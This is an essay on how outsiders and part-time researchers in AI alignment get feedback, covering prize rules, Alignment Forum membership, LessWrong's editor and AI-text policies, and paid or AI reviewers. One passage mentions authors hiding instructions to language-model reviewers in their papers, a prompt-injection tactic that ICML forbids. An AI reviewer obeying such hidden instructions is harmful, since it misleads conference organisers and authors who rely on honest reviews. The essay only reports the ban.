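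Oblinger proposed a different rule, under which any part of a person's work that had never won prize money could compete. A part-timer could then publish a draft, collect criticism for a year or more and enter the improved version. If it won, they could extend it and enter again, but only the new part would count. He hoped this would lead to fewer but better contributions.

His rule would also have drawbacks. A funder would sometimes pay for an essay that had been online for years, which the prize can't have motivated. Judges would have to work out which parts of a long project had already won something, and might have to decide how much credit to give a commenter who supplied the decisive argument. A funder could limit the first problem by accepting old work only if the author had substantially improved it since the contest opened, but judges would then have to read two versions.

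Open Philanthropy accepted essays that had already been posted, but only if they had first appeared between 23 September 2022 and 31 May 2023. An entrant could therefore post an essay in January, revise it in response to comments and submit it in May. It is unclear from the rules whether a thorough rewrite of an older essay would have counted as a new one. Schukraft relayed legal advice that people could submit the same essay to other contests or publications, provided they could still license it to Open Philanthropy.

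Researchers who are allowed to publish can still have reasons for secrecy. Porby, for example, was tempted to hold back information for a later prize. The judging criteria of the Open Philanthropy contest could also have encouraged secrecy, since they mainly rewarded essays for changing a judge's beliefs. If an essay had already persuaded a judge who read it online in January, it might not have changed that judge's beliefs in June. The organisers could have told judges to count the earlier change of mind, but this isn't in the rules.

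Whether a contest entrant benefits from keeping a draft secret depends on how much feedback would improve it. Suppose an unpublished essay has a 5% chance of winning, and criticism would raise that to 8%. Publishing a draft is then worthwhile unless copying and lost novelty bring the chance back below 5%. If the contest bans earlier publication, posting a draft reduces the chance to zero, so even an entrant who badly needs criticism will not post one. Private comments from a friend would avoid this problem, but they favour people who already know someone in the field.

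### Writing for approval

Feedback can also push researchers towards whatever their critics already like. This is a minor problem when a field has good tests, because an unpopular method that works will eventually win people over. In alignment, though, experts often can't agree on whether a finished piece of theory is good, so an author who wants comments, a grant or an invitation has a reason to produce work that senior researchers will consider good, whether or not it is. Some of those authors become senior and pass on the same preferences.

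The Alignment Forum's membership rules could reinforce this. According to its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the forum will probably offer membership only after several existing members are excited about someone's work. Members can promote other people's posts to the forum, so they influence both what appears there and who later becomes a member. At least one established researcher has complained that posts far from the forum's usual assumptions attracted fewer votes and less helpful replies.

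How harmful this is depends on how good the members' taste is. If they are right about which ideas are hopeless, a newcomer who learns to please them is learning to do better research. Most unconventional ideas from beginners probably are bad. But if the members share a mistake, the people best placed to notice it will have trouble getting them to listen. Nobody has measured which happens more often, and doing so would be hard without another way to judge the work.

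Independent researchers who live on six-month grants have to persuade the same small group of people repeatedly, which gives them more reason to conform than an engineer whose salary comes from unrelated work. The engineer can annoy senior alignment researchers without losing income. Part-timers may therefore be better critics of the field's assumptions than full-time independent researchers are, although they have less time to learn them.

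Judges could make it harder to win by imitating a famous researcher's vocabulary if they compared anonymous proposals and wrote down which specific failures each would prevent. ARC's contest worked a little like this, since a proposal had to survive a described counterexample. Anonymity is difficult to maintain, though, because the field is small enough for reviewers to recognise each other's ideas. Funders could also keep reviewers' scores and check several years later whether highly rated work proved more useful.

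### Forum membership and comments

In its first three years, from 2018 to 2021, the Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or about 4.5 comments per post. Several hundred researchers contributed, but only 50 to 100 were members. These figures are old, and they don't separate outsiders' posts from those by well-known researchers, which presumably got more attention.

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a complaint by someone who had applied for membership three times and received no direct reply. The writer and a co-author, Owen Shen, had spent months reviewing interpretability research. Their review appeared on the forum, but the writer wasn't a member and couldn't answer comments there. The writer thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it with other researchers.

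In the discussion of that post, a forum administrator apologised and said that a bug had prevented co-authors from replying. The administrator added that the forum did not answer applications and used them only to help decide whom to invite. Before starting the forum, the team had consulted researchers, nearly all of whom said they wouldn't take part in an open one because they expected the quality to be too low. The administrators had also decided against trial memberships and submission queues, partly because they lacked the time to run them.

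Opening the forum to everyone might drive away the experts whose comments made it attractive. But the applicant's main objection was to being left "waiting-and-hoping" for a member to notice a post on LessWrong. The forum later improved this without admitting everyone, by letting non-members submit work directly from August 2021. The AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* promises a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation of any rejection. In the meantime, the submission appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment on it.

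One sentence is very little feedback on months of work, but it could still be valuable if it identifies the main problem, such as an assumption that everyone else rejects. The forum doesn't appear to have published how many outsiders' submissions it accepts or how many comments they get. Both numbers would be easy to collect and would show whether the route works.

### Editors, offices and paid reviewers

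LessWrong also pays a professional editor, Justis, to comment on drafts. He explains in *PSA* that anyone with at least 100 karma can press a button to ask for help with anything from typos to the argument itself, and that he aims to reply within about a day. Requests have no fixed limit, and in four years the site had asked only one person to slow down.

Users who commented on the announcement of this free service described good results. One wrote that the editor had pointed out several of their recurring mistakes, and expected this to improve everything they wrote afterwards. Another got exactly the kind of feedback they wanted and saw what else to change, but had not yet published the draft because other things had taken priority. These commenters are probably happier with the service than most users, and nobody has compared drafts that went through it with drafts that didn't.

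The service is less suited to checking new research. Justis says he can follow most technical submissions, and a careful general reader can often find the step where an argument fails. But he is an editor and can't be expected to know every earlier attempt at a problem in alignment theory. If each draft took him two hours, he could read about 1,000 in a year of full-time work, while 6,000 outsiders might produce 18,000. Funded researchers also use the button. One commenter said Justis had helped with many of Redwood Research's posts over the previous 18 months.

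The karma requirement keeps out beginners, who probably need the help most, but it protects the one person providing feedback from unlimited requests. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Justis offers the same service, the threshold is 200 karma. Such arrangements can be fragile. In an earlier service, announced in *Feedback available for EA Forum drafts (suspended)*, Aaron offered to read anyone's post before publication as part of his job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He reported wide demand but later suspended the service. He invited anyone who wanted to take over to contact him, and said the Centre might be interested in hiring someone to continue it.

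Shared offices, such as the Foresight Institute's, come closest to giving independent researchers the informal conversations that colleagues have over lunch, but they do little for part-timers whose job is elsewhere. No study seems to have compared the work of independent researchers with and without a desk in such an office.

Conference workshops and journals could pay reviewers. Reviewing for computer-science conferences is compulsory and unpaid, according to Transformer, and some overworked academics have ChatGPT write their reviews. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has condemned this and has also forbidden authors to respond by hiding instructions to the language model in their papers.

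Two reviewers who spend three hours each would cost $900 at $150 an hour. That is more than a quarter of BlueDot's average Rapid Grant, which makes it expensive to add to every small project, but only about 2% of a $40,000 stipend. A funder could include a voucher for one expert review with each larger grant, to be used halfway through, when criticism can still change the result. Payment would persuade some experts to read a stranger's draft instead of doing other paid work, but it would not increase the number of experts, and time spent reviewing would still reduce the time available for research.

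### AI reviewers

Language models can read any number of drafts at any hour. *Announcing RoastMyPost* describes a tool that uses them to evaluate blog posts. The tool's makers said it was reasonably good at polishing and at finding basic errors, but not yet reliable enough to decide what a site should publish, and they expected it to improve with newer models.

Justis asks several language models for feedback on his own blog posts and recommends that people try both the models and his service. In 2025 he thought the models were poor at noticing subtle inconsistencies and often changed a sentence's meaning when trying to make it clearer. He admits he has a conflict of interest in making this comparison, and the models have improved since.

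A model can also imitate a particular critic. In a discussion of LessWrong's rules, one user described asking GPT-4.5 what a researcher who works on alignment with present-day methods would think of a draft. The user said the draft was now much better and "remains unpublished". This is a good use of a model because it can raise familiar objections before an expert spends time on them.

It is much less clear that a model can tell whether a new idea in alignment theory is worth pursuing. A beginner might respond to a model's criticism by adding caveats, as Kirgis and colleagues' research agents did, and end up with a polished paper about a bad idea. An experienced reader would need longer to find the flaw, because the paper would lack the usual signs of carelessness.

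### Machine-written submissions

Language models have also made experts and moderators warier of strangers' drafts. By March 2025, LessWrong was receiving more and more posts that looked machine-written, and it adopted a policy on them. Established users could use a model as an assistant if they added substantial value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. First-time writers could not include any AI-written text. A moderator said in the discussion that such text had become much harder to recognise within a month or two.

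In early 2026 LessWrong tightened its rules on text written by language models. Authors now have to put such text in a labelled block. An automatic detector scores posts, and the site rejects those that score above a threshold, even if the author is an established user. The site also lowered that threshold. LessWrong explained that readers take a post as a statement of what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, it doesn't help to hear that a model wrote the sentence and the author doesn't really agree with it.

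Some experienced writers objected. One dictated rough drafts, had a model tidy them in a style similar to earlier posts, and then edited the result. A moderator replied that light editing after dictation was fine. Another user was two-thirds of the way through a long series written the same way and was dismayed at the thought of labelling all of it. This user later reread the drafts, decided they were "basically useless" to other readers, and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. This is only one case, but it supports the moderators' suspicion that authors are bad at judging text a model has helped them write.

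Since 3 July 2026, the EA Forum (2026) has been trying automatic labels on posts, based on scores from Pangram, an AI-text detector that its moderators had found remarkably accurate. The forum had first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but careful people disclosed too much, while others claimed to have edited posts they had barely touched. Labels give genuine authors a chance of being read, but readers still have to sort through everything themselves.

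arXiv, the repository where machine-learning researchers post papers before peer review, took a different approach. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review at a journal or conference. Reports of new results were not affected. An outsider with an experiment could therefore still post it, but one who had written a long argument about alignment would first have to go through the slow process that preprints were meant to avoid.

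These rules probably do little direct harm to newcomers who write their own text. If 70 of every 100 first posts were machine-written, and a detector caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would reject about 67 machine-written posts and fewer than one human-written post. People who write English as a second language may be at more risk. LessWrong advises them to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation, which it says usually passes the detector. One user, who relied on Claude to turn their thoughts into ordinary prose, pointed to a comment written with its help that got 13 upvotes and one written without it that got one. The comments may have differed in other ways, but the ban on AI text puts this person at a disadvantage.

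The larger problem for newcomers is competition for moderators' time. If moderators have five hours a week for first posts, they can spend three minutes on each of 100 posts, but only 45 seconds on each of 400. *LW moderation: my current thoughts and questions* (2023) argues that the right standard depends on how many new people are arriving. Until then, LessWrong's moderators had generally approved posts that were earnest or reasonably well written, even if they thought the posts were bad, and had sometimes downvoted them afterwards. An ordinary first attempt could therefore get onto the site and attract a critical comment, but under a higher standard it may never appear.

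LessWrong publishes its rejections. According to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the list usually includes some explanation, and anyone can search it for good work that the moderators missed. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member describes reading the list to learn what not to do, and being surprised by how many posts had been rejected as machine-written. In *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, a writer who had posted to get feedback asked critics to explain their objections at a level a beginner could follow. The request is reasonable, but few moderators could grant it for every rejected post. The account doesn't show whether the rejection was a mistake.

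### Funded organisations lack outside critics too

An employee's colleagues may give quick feedback but share the same mistakes. Transformer argues that AI safety has become an insular field, in which a small number of people fund, employ, befriend and sometimes date one another. Companies and nonprofits can publish work on their own websites without sending it to anyone who might disagree. A former OpenAI researcher said that colleagues there found it much easier to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its dangers.

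Transformer gives two examples of how insularity might affect research. Academics who study language have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, tend to rediscover existing methods. Other researchers have compared work on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with studies of ape language from 50 years ago. They worry that people who already believe in the danger will read too much into ambiguous behavior. They still think the danger deserves study, but want stricter experiments.

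Several readers of Transformer's article thought this was unfair or out of date. One said most MATS scholars publish at main conferences, and that the UK AI Security Institute had made a big effort to involve traditional academics. Another pointed out that the field now includes companies, government institutes, universities, nonprofits and a few independent researchers, and that their approaches are very different. This reader doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison. But someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the article, saying the field spent too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions.

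The replies show that the field has become more open, but they are weaker evidence that its work gets enough scrutiny. Conference reviewers can check an experiment's statistics without asking whether the problem matters, and the NeurIPS experiments showed that two committees often disagree about the same paper. Much company research never reaches a conference. An organisation with 50 staff can discuss its work at length without anyone there doubting the premise of its research agenda.

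A nonprofit could send a draft to two part-time researchers with relevant backgrounds, pay them perhaps $900 per review, and publish their criticism with its reply. An economist or a security engineer who reads alignment papers in the evenings might notice an assumption that everyone at the nonprofit has stopped questioning. The reviewers would also see unfinished professional work and learn how experienced researchers defend it, which they could otherwise hear only in the office.
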